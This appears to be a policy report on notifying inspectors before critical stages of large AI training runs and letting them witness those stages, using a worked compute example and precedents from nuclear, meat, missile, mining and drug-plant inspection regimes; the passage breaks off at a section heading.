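# Witnessed checkpoints and advance notice for inspecting large AI training runs

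## What is a large training run, and what would inspectors come to see?

A training run is the computation that produces an AI model, or trains an existing model further, by repeatedly adjusting the numbers inside it. The largest runs use tens to hundreds of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months, according to *TrainMover* (2024), a paper on keeping such runs going through breakdowns. Only a few companies can carry out runs this large. Some researchers and public bodies want outsiders to be able to check these runs because a model acquires any dangerous abilities it has during training. Their proposals raise the practical questions of whether the developer must tell inspectors before a critical stage begins and whether the inspectors may then be on site while it happens.

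### Weights, steps and checkpoints

A language model consists of billions or trillions of numbers, called weights or parameters, that determine how it predicts what comes next in a piece of text. When training begins, the weights are random and the predictions are useless. Each training step improves the predictions a little. The chips take a batch of text, split into word fragments called tokens, and compute the model's prediction for each next token. They compare the predictions with the real text to get a single number for the error, called the loss. They then calculate which way to move each weight to reduce the loss, move all the weights by a small amount, and start on the next batch.

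A run repeats that step hundreds of thousands of times. A normal step on Meta's cluster takes about 20 seconds, according to *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026). The loss falls steeply at first, then slowly. For the model in the *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026), the loss ended near 1.7 after 7.1 trillion tokens, which corresponds to a typical probability of about 18% for the correct next token.

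In pre-training, a model learns to predict text in bulk. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (Llama Team at Meta, 2024) explains that a model fresh from pre-training has a rich command of language but does not yet follow instructions, and calls all later training post-training. In one form of post-training, reinforcement learning (RL), the model writes answers to set tasks, a program or another model scores them, and the training step shifts the weights towards answers that score well. The Llama Team mostly avoided RL in 2024 because they found it less stable and harder to scale. In the Instella report, two years later, RL is an ordinary stage that follows pre-training, further training on selected data ("mid-training") and training on long documents.

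RL also splits the chips into two groups, rollout workers that generate answers and learners that adjust the weights, which may run out of sync. According to *A Survey on RLOps for Large Language Models* (2026), saving and restoring such a run requires coordinating several states.

The saved copy, called a checkpoint, contains the weights and whatever else a restart needs. Engineers can use it to resume the run or to test the model as it stood at that moment. Developers save checkpoints because hardware fails. On the cluster in *Fire-Flyer AI-HPC* (2024), the software saves one roughly every five minutes, so a breakdown loses only the last few minutes of work. Checkpoints interest inspectors because developers already produce them. A witnessed checkpoint is one that the developer saves in front of inspectors, or registers with them at the time, so that inspectors can detect later changes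 to it.

### What staff and machines do for months

During a large training run, staff mostly watch graphs while the machines work. The Llama Team counted 466 interruptions, 47 of them planned, during 54 days of training Llama 3 on up to 16,384 chips. Software handled nearly all of them, and only three required significant human intervention. Recovery has not always been so automated. *Characterization of Large Language Model Development in the Datacenter* (2024) describes developers taking turns on call and usually restarting broken runs by hand from the last checkpoint.

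Breakdowns are routine at this scale. Salpekar and colleagues put the failure rate for 100,000 chips at one every 18 minutes. Their harder cases involve chips that keep running but return wrong numbers. In one, 32 neighbouring weights out of 2 trillion suddenly jumped to enormous values, and the engineers had to work backwards from the weights to find the faulty machine. Such investigations took from several hours to several days. Staff therefore follow the loss step by step, along with other diagnostics, and watch for sudden spikes. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), a report on the model of that name, shows a complete loss curve with a single isolated spike.

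People also change the run while it is going, and this matters more for inspection than the breakdowns do. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports 9,582 deliberate restarts in three months, all to adjust code or data, across some 778,000 training jobs of every size. One ten-day stretch on 1,000 chips consisted of 28 separate starts. After a deliberate restart, the engineers sometimes deliberately go back several steps and check that the new loss curve matches the old one bit for bit. The Llama Team changed the mixture of training text during pre-training, raising the share of non-English text, mathematics and newer web pages and lowering the share of text that had turned out to be poor. A description of the run that is accurate when the developer files it on the first day may therefore be out of date by day 100.

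### An example run

This report uses one illustrative training run throughout, with round figures. A developer has 100,000 chips, each doing 4×10^14 useful operations a second, and trains a model of 2 trillion parameters on 42 trillion tokens.

The figures in the example are invented but not far from published ones. The Llama Team got 4×10^14 operations a second per chip when using 16,384 chips. Salpekar and colleagues trained on about 98,000 chips and mention a model with 2 trillion parameters, though that model uses only some of its parameters on each token, while the one in the example uses all of them.

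Training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations, follows from a standard rule of thumb:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

The rule multiplies by 6 because each weight takes part in about two operations per token when the model makes its prediction (a multiplication and an addition) and about four more when the chips work out the correction. For Llama 3, which has 405 billion parameters and was trained on 15.6 trillion tokens, the rule gives 3.8×10^25 operations, which matches the figure the Llama Team published. For the example run, it gives 6 × 2×10^12 × 42×10^12, or about 5×10^26 operations.

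Together the chips do 4×10^19 operations a second, or about 3.5×10^24 a day. Dividing the totals by that rate gives the timeline in the "no stoppages" column below. The table includes rows for 10^25 and 10^26 because those are legal thresholds. The last two columns apply the shares of effective training time that Salpekar and colleagues found at this scale: 44% when every failure halts the whole cluster, and 80% with their own method, which keeps the healthy part running.

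| Point in the run | Share of the run done | No stoppages | 80% effective time | 44% effective time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 operations | 2% | day 2.9 | day 3.6 | day 6.6 |
| 10^26 operations | 20% | day 29 | day 36 | day 66 |
| End of pre-training | 100% | about day 145 | about day 181 | about day 330 |

The no-stoppage days are the figures to remember when the example returns. The other columns show that any date a developer announces for a stage is a forecast, which can slip by a week or by more than a month. The count of operations is a steadier marker of progress. At 20 seconds a step, training takes roughly 630,000 steps, so the developer always has a close idea of how far along the run is. Any RL afterwards would add to these totals.

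An inspector can tell little about a training run's size from its duration alone. The *Salamandra Technical Report* (2025) estimates around 215 days of training for a model of only 40 billion parameters. The inspector also needs to know how many chips the run used and how fast they worked.

### Who the inspectors might be, and what they want to know

The most familiar candidate for inspector is a regulator in the developer's own country. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023), which proposes a way to monitor the chips used in training, notes that such a regulator can require companies to keep records and penalise those it catches breaking the rules.

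The inspector could also be a rival state. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, ask in effect how the United States and China could each confirm that the other was keeping a bilateral agreement. The motive, according to *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), is that a state may refuse to limit its own AI development if it cannot trust others to do the same. An international body could do the checking for both sides. Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, treat the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, as the closest precedent for visits to AI developers. Finally, the inspector could be a hired evaluator, an outside firm or institute that examines a developer's work under contract and sees what the contract allows.

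Different inspectors would assume different amounts of cheating. Shavit plans for a developer that would break a rule only if it could still appear to comply, and his design has to work even against government hackers. Scher and Thiergart likewise expect well-resourced states to try to defeat the checks. An evaluator invited by the developer may start with more trust and also have less power to insist.

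Inspectors will have one or more of three aims. One is to check whether the training run complies with a rule. Shavit lists what such a rule might cover: the total training compute, the contents of the training data (such as whether they include code for attacking computers), the share of steps that use RL, or the model's scores on agreed tests. A rule can combine these, for instance by capping a model's score on some test if its RL training on code exceeded a set amount of compute.

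A second aim is to judge safety. Wasil and colleagues would have inspectors review code, check whether the developer runs its tests and applies its safeguards properly, and interview key staff about their security concerns. Inspectors could also compare the developer's conduct with its safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that an activity is safe enough to go ahead.

The remaining aim is early warning. Wasil and colleagues count a warning as early if it comes before a state has gained any meaningful advantage from breaking an agreement. Shavit also has a milder use in mind, in which reports on large runs make regulators aware of new capabilities. Timing often matters more for early warning than for checking whether rules were followed. Good records can prove in month six that the example run passed 10^26 operations on day 29, which may be enough to fine somebody but is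 too late for a government that wanted to act in the first month.

### Stage notice and visit notice

In discussions of inspections, "notice" can mean two things. The developer gives inspectors stage notice before a defined stage of a run, and inspectors give the developer visit notice before they arrive.

The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a short brief by independent scientists, describes stage notice, in which developers would notify their government or an international body before training a highly capable model. Visit notice concerns the inspections themselves. Wasil and colleagues distinguish periodic inspections from challenge inspections, which inspectors can call at short notice on suspicion, and from continuous monitoring, in which inspectors are always on site and don't need to give visit notice.

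A rule can require one kind of notice without the other. The developer in the example might have to report in advance that its run will pass 10^26 operations around day 29, while inspectors could still arrive unannounced on day 60. Arguments about whether stage notice helps inspectors therefore don't settle whether developers should be warned of visits, or vice versa.

### Witness points and hold points

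Stage notice does not settle whether work must wait for an inspection. The building trade distinguishes hold points from witness points. According to Hutchies' *Hold and Witness Points*, part of an Australian builder's quality manual, work may not go past a hold point until a designated person authorises it. A witness point gives another party an opportunity to inspect, and work may continue afterwards whether or not that party inspects. Elsewhere, the manual lists the client, a certifier or a regulator as the possible inspecting party. InfraLens' *Witness Point*, an entry on a construction glossary site, gives a typical wait of 24 to 48 hours for the inspector, after which the builder proceeds.

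In a training run, a witness point is a stage that the developer must announce so that inspectors can attend, but the run may continue even if they don't come. A hold point is a stage beyond which the run may not continue until an authorised person releases it. If 10^26 operations were a witness point in the example, the developer would tell the inspectors beforehand and train through day 29 without stopping. If it were a hold point, the run would stop there, and each day of waiting would waste about 3.5×10^24 operations unless the developer used the chips for other work.

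The start of a run can also be a hold point. Under the UN Scientific Advisory Board's scheme, companies that rent out computing power would verify the developer's notification before granting access to large-scale computing, so a developer using rented chips could not begin until that check was complete.

### The question

Should developers have to notify inspectors before the critical stages of large training runs, and should inspectors be able to attend those stages on site?

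The first reason for saying yes is that nobody can attend a stage they have not heard about. On day 29 of the example run, the count of operations passes 10^26 and nothing changes in the building. Without notice, an outsider would have to infer the moment from signs such as power consumption. If a state is trying to hide what the chips are doing, Scher and Thiergart expect it to be difficult to tell even the kind of work from such signs.

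The first reason for saying no is that watching computers run may show little. Shavit writes that there is "no easily-observable difference" between training a model for social benefit and training one for criminal misuse, since the hardware is the same and only the code and data may differ. Inspectors who came on day 29 would find racks of chips, spread over several buildings at this scale, and engineers with a loss curve on a screen. Wasil and colleagues would have inspectors examine mainly records, code and staff's answers to questions, much of which would still be available the following week. Counting chips and looking for signs of tampering do require a visit, though seldom on one particular day.

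## How do inspectors witness critical stages of physical operations?

Other industries have long had rules on when inspectors must be told about a stage of work and whether the work must wait for them. The rules for building reactors, testing nuclear weapons, slaughtering animals and making missiles differ in who gives notice and how early, what inspectors may see, and whether inspectors can stop the work.

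### Building and starting a reactor

A hold point is most useful where later work will hide earlier work. For example, somebody has to check a weld before a contractor pours concrete around it, because nobody can look at it afterwards. In the United States, the quality-assurance rules for nuclear plants provide for such stops in Criterion X of Appendix B to Part 50 of the federal energy regulations. Under the corresponding rule for storing spent fuel, in FindLaw's *Licensee and certificate holder inspection*, the company's own "designated representative" both checks the work at a hold point and allows it to continue.

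The person who releases a hold point normally acts for the company that holds the licence. The spent-fuel rule requires the company to mark any mandatory hold points in its documents for the job, but doesn't list the stages that need one. The company largely chooses those stages through its quality-assurance programme. Appendix B, as reproduced in TECO-Westinghouse's *10CFR50 appendixB*, requires the applicant to set up this programme in writing as early as practicable.

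This arrangement works reasonably well between an owner and a contractor, because the owner will bear the consequences of a bad weld, but it is less effective when the owner is the one in a hurry. An AI developer could also have its own safety staff release each stage of a run, but outsiders would then learn only that the developer was satisfied.

The spent-fuel rule also covers work that nobody can inspect directly. The company must instead monitor the processing methods, equipment and staff. It must both inspect and monitor where either alone would be inadequate for quality control.

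The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has its own hold point at the end of construction. A company with a combined licence, which covers both building and running a reactor, may not operate it until the NRC finds that the plant meets the acceptance criteria in the licence. *Operation under a combined license*, in the government's online edition of its regulations (eCFR), requires the company to give the NRC at least 270 days' notice of the date it plans to load fuel and to update the NRC every 30 days after that.

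The NRC also publishes a public notice at least 180 days before the planned loading date, and anyone whose interests the plant may affect has 60 days to request a hearing. The request must show that the plant has missed or will miss one of the criteria, and that the specific consequences would undermine reasonable assurance of public safety. The Commission tries to decide within 180 days of its notice or by the planned loading date, whichever is later. If it grants a hearing, it can let the reactor run in the meantime if it has reasonable assurance that the public will be safe.

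The statute behind the rule requires the NRC to write into the licence the tests the company must perform and the criteria it must meet (OpenJurist, *42 USC 2235*), so the parties should have little left to argue about later over what counts as passing. The NRC may even find some of the criteria met on the day it issues the licence (eCFR). Part 53, a newer set of reactor rules, also bans operation before the NRC finds that the criteria are met (eCFR).

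Vogtle 3, a reactor in Georgia, had to satisfy 398 of these items. POWER's *Vogtle 3 Gets NRC's Approval to Begin Operation in Significant Regulatory Milestone* quotes a statement from Georgia Power describing years of work to submit the documentation, which ended on 29 July 2022. The NRC reviewed each submission, made targeted inspections of the plant and cleared the reactor to operate the following week. The NRC had the power to keep the reactor shut, but its inspectors did not need to watch 398 tests because they relied mainly on the company's filings and targeted visits.

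The NRC's 270-day notice period would suit a training run badly. In the example run, pre-training takes about 145 days without stoppages, so a developer would have to announce its end date about 125 days before the run started. That date would be little better than a guess, and the updates every 30 days would be more useful than the original notice. A reactor's owner can easily give long notice because a reactor takes years to build.

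### Measuring a nuclear explosion

Nuclear testing is the closest parallel to a training run nearing a compute threshold, because one side declares an event near a numerical limit and the other side comes to measure it. The Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1974, forbids underground nuclear weapon tests with a yield above 150 kilotons of TNT. Seismometers in other countries can detect an explosion of that size. But the strength of the tremor depends on the surrounding rock as well as the yield, so the two sides can dispute a yield estimated from a distance.

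From 1983, the Reagan administration pressed for routine measurement at the test site because it considered distant readings too imprecise, though earlier US administrations had accepted them as precise enough. It wanted to use a hydrodynamic method, which follows the shock wave through the rock. In the American version, CORRTEX, engineers lower a cable into the ground close to the nuclear device. The shock wave crushes the cable as it spreads, and instruments on the surface record how quickly the cable shortens. In the same rock, a bigger explosion crushes more cable in the same time, so the engineers can calculate the yield.

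The dispute over methods delayed ratification of the treaty. According to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Joint Verification Experiment*, senior specialists from both countries' weapons laboratories met in Geneva in 1987 to help the diplomats, and the two sides decided to settle the dispute by experiment. They would set off one explosion in Nevada and one at Semipalatinsk, in Soviet Kazakhstan, and both sides would measure each yield on site to compare the accuracy of their methods.

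The Nevada test took place on 17 August 1988. The White House said that day that scientists, technicians and observers from each country would attend the test at the other's site and then discuss the results of both tests (Reagan Library, 1988). After the Semipalatinsk test on 14 September, the White House claimed that the experiments had demonstrated the "effectiveness and nonintrusiveness of CORRTEX, our preferred method" (Reagan Library, 1988). The White House was judging its own side's method, so the claim deserves some caution, but it does show that the method had to be both effective and nonintrusive. A cable close to a bomb can pick up signals that reveal something of the bomb's design, and no state would accept a measurement that revealed such secrets.

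The two governments signed a new verification protocol in June 1990, and the treaty came into force that December. Under the protocol, the testing state gives notice months before a test and declares the planned yield. If the declared yield is above set levels, all well below 150 kilotons, the other state may send a team to the test site to measure the shock wave or examine the rock.

Low trigger levels make it harder for a state to avoid inspection by understating a test's yield. If the right to measure had begun at 150 kilotons, a state planning a 170-kiloton test could have declared 149 and avoided a visit, and distant seismometers might not have exposed the difference. With a much lower trigger, the same state would have to understate the yield several-fold, which seismometers are far more likely to detect. A compute rule could similarly give inspectors the right to attend well before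 a run reaches the legal limit.

The visitors also need the long notice to ship equipment, prepare a hole and agree on the arrangements. Their cable must be in the ground before the explosion because they can't take the measurement afterward.

The test is a witness point, so the visiting team cannot delay it. The protocol has had little use because the Soviet Union held its last test in October 1990, before the treaty came into force, and the United States stopped testing in September 1992.

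### Inspectors on the slaughter line

Slaughterhouses work every day, so a separate notice for each critical stage would be impractical. Under US law, a plant instead gives notice by agreeing its working hours with the Food Safety and Inspection Service (FSIS). Under the rule in GovInfo's *Schedule of operations* (2023), the plant may not slaughter or carry out any other operation that requires inspection "except under the supervision of a Program employee", meaning a federal meat inspector.

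This hold point recurs all day, so the plant has to build the inspector's timetable into its own. The version of the rule in LegalFix's *Schedule of operations* allows only one interruption once the inspector's shift begins, a lunch period of up to an hour at roughly the same time every day. GovInfo (2020) gives the basic working week as five consecutive eight-hour days, from Monday to Friday where possible, including the time inspectors need to put on their gear and walk to their stations. A plant that wants an extra shift has to meet the agency's requirements for one.

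Inspectors examine the animals before slaughter and the carcasses afterwards. The regulations also cover the layout of the line, so the plant has to allow for inspection when designing it. For example, an inspector at the carcass inspection station must be able to see the back of the carcass easily. Inspectors bring their own flashlights and triers, which are probes for sampling meat.

FSIS can supervise a plant without keeping an inspector in the building. According to *"Time"-ly Tip from Dr. Doom*, a note to the industry from the law firm OFW Law, FSIS supervises some plants through continuous on-site inspection and others through a patrol inspector who covers an area. FSIS counts as "constructively present" at every plant on the patrol inspector's round. Slaughter lines get continuous inspection, while patrols cover plants that process meat after slaughter. A draft AI treaty cites meat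 inspection as a precedent, and anyone who borrows from that precedent would have to specify which kind of presence they want.

### Watching the gate at Votkinsk

American inspectors lived for years beside a missile plant in Votkinsk without ever seeing its production line. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned whole classes of American and Soviet land-based missiles, including the Soviet SS-20, which the plant had assembled. The plant went on assembling a permitted missile, the SS-25, which had a similar-looking first stage and a canister of similar size and weight. American negotiators worried that a banned missile could leave the plant inside a permitted missile's canister.

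The Federation of American Scientists' *INF Continuous Portal Monitoring Inspections* describes the solution, which was to watch the exit. The United States could station up to 30 inspectors at the plant, 24 hours a day, for up to 13 years. They could monitor the gates and patrol the perimeter but not go inside. The first 24 arrived on 2 July 1988 in what was then a closed city of 100,000 people.

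The inspectors weighed and measured railcars that were large and heavy enough to carry a banned missile, and they used an imaging system to see the length and diameter of the missile inside. They had to distinguish the second stage of the banned SS-20, which was 2.87 metres long, from that of the permitted SS-25, which was 3.07 metres long. Eight times a year they could also pick a missile and have its canister opened. The Soviet side did not know which missiles they would choose, so any banned missile it tried to slip through might be found.

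Soviet inspectors had a matching post at Magna, Utah, outside a Hercules plant that had made rocket motors for the banned Pershing II until 1987. They could stop, measure and weigh any vehicle above a certain size as it left. The Moscow Times' *How 2 Cold War Foes Implemented the INF Treaty* describes them painstakingly checking every vehicle long enough to hold a banned missile. The United States had accepted the post for reciprocity. If the Soviet Union stopped assembling lookalike missiles for 12 months in a row after the second year, both sides would lose their right to monitor the gates.

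The inspection protocol, as reproduced on the Federation of American Scientists website, barred inspectors from interfering directly with activities at the factory and required them to avoid needlessly delaying its operation. They could ask their escorts to explain anything unclear. Unresolved questions went into the inspection report, with any photographs. A member of each side signed every recorded measurement, so neither side could later dispute what the instrument had shown.

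Much of the protocol deals with the difficulties of hosting the other side's inspectors for years. The host had 20 days to reject anyone on the list of proposed resident inspectors. Inspectors could travel up to 50 kilometres from the site with permission, but only for leisure. Their own government paid for their stay, and they remained bound to secrecy after the posting ended unless that government allowed them to speak.

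Inspectors stationed at a site need little notice. Under START, a later treaty on long-range missiles, US monitors worked at the Votkinsk plant from January 1995, according to *Making the World Safer*, a newsletter from the US Defense Threat Reduction Agency. When a large enough object was about to leave a monitored plant, an escort had to declare it at least 30 minutes before it reached the gate, according to the State Department's *Procedures for Continuous Monitoring*. Nuclear tests required months of notice because inspectors had to travel across the world and install equipment, whereas the inspectors and equipment at Votkinsk were already in place.

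### What the inspectors could learn by attending

The arrangements differ most in the power to stop the work.

| Operation | Who gives notice | How long before | What inspectors may see | Can they stop the work? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hold point in nuclear construction | Usually the contractor, to the licence holder's representative | As the job's documents specify | The work at that stage | Yes, by withholding consent |
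| Starting a reactor | The licence holder, to the NRC | 270 days before fuel loading, with updates every 30 days | Test results and the plant itself | Yes, the reactor may not operate without the NRC's finding |
| Nuclear test | The testing state, to the other state | Months | The shock wave and the rock, with the visitors' own instruments | No |
| Slaughter | The plant, through its agreed hours | A standing timetable | Animals and carcasses | Yes, slaughter requires supervision |
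| Missile assembly at Votkinsk | The host's escorts, under START | At least 30 minutes before a large object arrives | Vehicles leaving the plant and, under the INF Treaty, the inside of eight canisters a year | No, though they can check vehicles at the gate |

Inspectors' power to stop work has little to do with how much they can find out. Visitors at a nuclear test had no power to stop it, but they left with a measurement of the quantity that the treaty limited. An official who can refuse a release may rely entirely on paperwork prepared by others.

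The visits to test sites and the monitoring at Votkinsk were informative partly because the inspectors knew where to be and when. A nuclear device explodes in one shaft at one moment, and a missile that leaves a fenced plant by rail has to pass through a gate. A slaughterhouse brings each carcass past the inspection station. In reactor construction, the evidence builds up over years in thousands of places, so the NRC relies on records and selected visits and doesn't try to witness everything, even though it has the right to attend.

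It also helped arms inspectors a great deal to have something physical to measure. The two sides had agreed beforehand what a result would mean, whether a yield above 150 kilotons or a missile stage 20 centimetres too short, and the inspectors did not have to take the host's word for the reading. Meat inspectors have no single number to use and rely on trained judgment, which is harder to write into a treaty between rivals. The NRC has agreed criteria, but the company runs the tests, so the reliability of the result depends on how well the NRC checks the company.

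Witnessing an operation is worth much less if the host can do the same thing unobserved somewhere else. Large nuclear explosions are hard to hide because distant seismometers register them. Monitoring the gates at Votkinsk gave less protection, since it could show that no SS-20s were leaving that plant but not what was happening at others. The treaty relied on other measures, including short-notice inspections, to cover other declared sites. Animals are easy to slaughter in secret, and US law compensates by generally requiring an official inspection mark on meat that is sold. The test ban had no similar later check, so without seismometers a state could have invited inspectors to measure a 140-kiloton test and set off a 300-kiloton one somewhere else.

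## Does warning of a visit help the inspected party hide violations?

A host who knows when inspectors are coming may have time to clean up the site, and so may not need a second one to cheat. Notice helps a violator when hiding the evidence takes less time than the notice allows. A day is enough to shred a notebook but not to replace a factory's contaminated pipes, so a day's notice could ruin an inspection of the records but do little harm to an inspection of the pipes. For a training run, the effect of notice depends largely on how fast a developer can change digital evidence, which may take only minutes.

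### When cheating pays

Game theorists have modelled inspections since the early 1960s, when the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency commissioned studies of the subject. Avenhaus (2004), in *Applications of Inspection Games*, derives a simple condition for deterrence. A party that faces inspection will comply if

chance of detection × penalty > chance of escape × gain

where the gain is what the party gets from a violation that nobody detects. Put another way, the chance of detection must exceed gain ÷ (gain + penalty).

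Suppose a violation would bring a developer $10 million if it went unnoticed and cost $40 million if inspectors found it. To deter the violation, the chance of detection has to be above 10 ÷ 50, or 20%. If unannounced visits give a 30% chance, the expected penalty is $12 million and the expected gain is $7 million, so the developer complies. If inspectors give notice and the developer manages to hide the evidence half the time before they arrive, the chance of detection falls to 15%. The expected penalty then falls to $6 million and the expected gain rises to $8.5 million, so the violation pays. With notice, the penalty would have to be above about $57 million to deter the violation.

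Bigger fines may deter a company, but they work poorly between states. If a state stood to gain five times as much from breaking a treaty as it would lose when caught, inspectors would need a better than 83% chance of catching it to deter it. If advance notice lowered that chance, the loss would be hard to make up in other ways.

Inspectors still have good reason to publicise how often and how strictly they check. Avenhaus shows why in a version of the game that includes false alarms. If a state always complied, visits could only do harm, by raising false alarms, so the inspectors would be tempted not to inspect. The state can anticipate this, so it cheats some of the time. Full compliance becomes a stable outcome once the inspectors credibly commit to inspecting at a set level of strictness. They can publish that policy without announcing the dates of visits.

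Ticket checks on Munich's public transport, Avenhaus's other example, suggest that inspections may catch fewer violators when people can see the inspector coming. Dodging the fare stops saving money once the share of passengers checked reaches the fare divided by the fine, which would be one in twenty for a €3 fare and a €60 fine. Munich's actual figures were close to this balance. In the model, fines should then cover the cost of the inspectors, but in 1997 they covered about half. Avenhaus suspects that habitual fare-dodgers often recognised the inspectors before checks began, though he also thinks the inspectors paid too little attention to who travels when.

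### Warnings in coal mines and reactors

The best-documented harm from warnings occurred at an American coal mine. The Federal Mine Safety and Health Act of 1977 bans advance notice of federal inspections, according to International Coal News. On 5 April 2010, an explosion killed 29 miners at Upper Big Branch, a West Virginia mine owned by a subsidiary of Massey Energy. The Mine Safety and Health Administration (MSHA), which inspects American mines, then investigated both the company and its own conduct.

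The company routinely warned staff of inspections. According to Power Magazine's summary of the investigators' account, security guards radioed the mine office when inspectors arrived, and dispatchers passed the news underground and tracked the inspectors' movements. Staff could then correct violations, stop production, or push more air through the area the inspectors were about to visit. MSHA's internal review (2012) also found that foremen used the warnings to correct violations before inspectors got underground.

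These warnings gave the mine only the time it took inspectors to get from the gate to the working area. That was enough to hide poor airflow, because airflow is easy to change and leaves little trace. An inspector who measures good airflow at eleven o'clock learns nothing about the airflow at ten. Some of the other corrections may have been real repairs that outlasted the visit, and in those cases the warning did some good.

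There is strong evidence that the warnings were meant to hide violations, and of how they were used to do so, but no one can tell how many violations inspectors missed. MSHA found that the company had used the warnings to conceal violations, and a federal court convicted its chief of security of lying about the practice. Gary May, the mine's superintendent, admitted conspiring to give warnings, falsify record books and alter the ventilation before inspectors could get underground, according to the U.S. Department of Labor. Inspectors still saw a good deal despite the warnings, since MSHA had issued more orders for one class of serious violation at Upper Big Branch in the year before the explosion than at any other coal mine.

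Surprise visits would not have exposed everything either. The internal review also found that the company had concealed several injuries by not reporting them, which it could do with or without warning of a visit.

Tip-offs continued even after the disaster. In a blitz two weeks later, MSHA inspected 57 coal mines and caught at least two of them warning their staff. At four other operations, its inspectors took over the phone lines before anyone could warn of their arrival. In 2012, the head of MSHA complained that warnings were still too common and that the penalties were too weak to deter them. Avenhaus's condition is not met when a mine can avoid a costly shutdown with one radio call and risks only a modest fine.

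Nuclear power plants face the same problem. Many have a federal inspector on site most days, so what matters is whether workers know which room the inspector is about to enter. *Inspections*, section 50.70 of the energy rules in the Code of Federal Regulations, requires a power reactor's licence holder to ensure that its staff and contractors do not communicate an authorised inspector's arrival or presence unless the inspector asks them to. The NRC has cited plants over the years because workers tipped off colleagues, according to an agency article that Kearney (2017) reposted.

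To surprise the host, inspectors therefore need to arrive unannounced and get access quickly, and the host's staff must keep the visit quiet. An AI company would need a similar rule, because a receptionist could alert every engineer with one chat message.

### Surprise visits to drug factories

Before the pandemic, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) usually inspected American drug plants without notice but gave foreign plants up to 12 weeks' warning, according to Cooley's *FDA Expands Unannounced Inspections at Foreign Manufacturing Facilities* (2025). The difference was largely for practical reasons. Bioprocess Online (2025) lists visas, interpreters and the need to ensure the plant would be open when the investigator arrived.

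Between January 2014 and August 2015, FDA tried cutting its notice of inspections in India to one business day or less. Newsweek (2019) describes the first visit, to a plant in northern India owned by the drug maker Ranbaxy. FDA had planned it for a Monday, but an official feared that word had already leaked, so he booked flights outside the agency's travel system and moved the visit to Sunday morning. Two investigators arrived early and went straight to the quality control laboratory. The account is journalism about a single visit, but it shows that a secret date can leak through a travel booking.

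GAO (2022), the US Congress's audit office, reports that after the initiative FDA stopped involving the factories in arranging its investigators' visas and hotels. Those arrangements had been an obvious way for factories to learn of a visit in advance.

The Indian initiative was badly designed for testing the effect of surprise. FDA decided not to extend it partly because it lacked a sufficient protocol and evaluation criteria, and because the agency still had to analyse the data. If investigators found more violations than before, the short notice could have been the cause, but so could the choice of factories or a more suspicious team. An experiment could separate these causes by randomly assigning similar factories to announced and unannounced visits and using equally experienced teams for both.

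FDA later planned to test whether unannounced and short-notice visits were better than, worse than or equivalent to announced ones, in both cost and public health. Congress set aside $3.5 million in the 2021 budget for the pilots. Citeline's *US FDA Takes A Scientific Look At Hot-Button Issue* describes a controlled comparison built on a statistical model. Visits under the new pilot began in India in March 2022, and according to GAO, FDA had made progress on the pilot by May 2024. Nearly 90% of FDA's foreign inspections in the 2023 budget year were still announced.

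In May 2025, the FDA said it would expand unannounced inspections to foreign makers of food, essential medicines and other medical products, and complained of a "double standard" that favoured foreign firms (FDA, 2025). According to the FDA Law Blog, the agency also claimed that it found serious deficiencies more than twice as often abroad as at home, even though foreign manufacturers often had weeks to prepare. The comparison shows that inspectors can still find plenty of deficiencies after weeks of warning. But it gives limited support for the policy, because foreign factories may have been worse to begin with, and we can't tell from it how much more inspectors would have found without the warning.

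The effect could still be large, even though the evidence on its size is weak. In Duke Fuqua's *Professors Say the FDA Should Resume Rate of Inspections*, David Ridley, a Duke University professor who has studied FDA inspections, says that bad firms have used advance notice to hide quality problems. He would also test more of the drugs themselves. Such tests don't depend on surprise, because tidying a factory doesn't fix a bad tablet.

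Surprise inspections are also hard to arrange from far away. US-based investigators may need several months to get visas and make travel plans, whereas FDA staff stationed in India and China can arrive at short notice. Those staff carried out only about 11% of foreign inspections in the 2019 budget year, and FDA has struggled for years to fill their posts.

### How nuclear inspectors set their notice

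The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) must give at least 24 hours' notice in most cases under its Additional Protocol, an agreement that widens inspectors' access beyond a country's ordinary nuclear safeguards agreement. Two hours is enough when inspectors are already at a site and want to see another place on it, according to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *IAEA Additional Protocol* (2021). The Congressional Research Service's *States' Obligations Under Additional Protocols to IAEA Comprehensive Safeguards Agreements* notes that they may give less than two hours in exceptional circumstances.

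The two notice periods make sense given how long it takes to hide evidence. Once inspectors are on a site, staff in the next building know they are there, and a full day would let them carry away papers or small equipment. Two hours gives them much less time. A day's notice at a more distant location is less of a problem if the evidence is something like an enrichment plant, which fills a hall and leaves traces of uranium there.

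At Iran's Fordow plant, such evidence survived a day's delay. In January 2023, inspectors noticed that Iran was running two groups of linked centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, in an arrangement substantially different from the one it had declared. Samples they took the next day contained uranium enriched to 84%, not far below weapon grade, according to the Arms Control Association's *Iran Agrees to Increase Nuclear Transparency*.

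The inspectors could return the next day because enrichment plants get unusually close attention, and inspectors who come every day have little need for surprise visits. The Iran Primer's *Problems for IAEA Monitoring in Iran* explains that the 2015 nuclear deal had provided for daily access to Iran's enrichment plants for 15 years. Iran had cut back inspectors' access in 2021 and 2022, however.

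Short notice helps little if visits are too rare. The IAEA therefore sets "timeliness goals", which determine how often and how intensively it checks a country's declared material. For highly enriched uranium, the goal is to detect the diversion of one significant quantity, roughly enough for a bomb, within a month (restated in IAEA (2026)). The Institute for Science and International Security's *Analysis of August 2024 IAEA Iran Verification Report* (2024) estimated that Iran could make its first 25 kilograms of weapon-grade uranium in about a week. It warned that inspectors might not detect this promptly if Iran delayed their access.

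Inspectors have to give less notice than a developer needs to hide a violation, and leave less time between checks than the developer needs to benefit from one. Both measures work only if the inspectors can get in. After military attacks on Iran's nuclear facilities in June 2025, the IAEA told Iran at the end of July that verification of its enriched uranium was already overdue.

### What notice is good for

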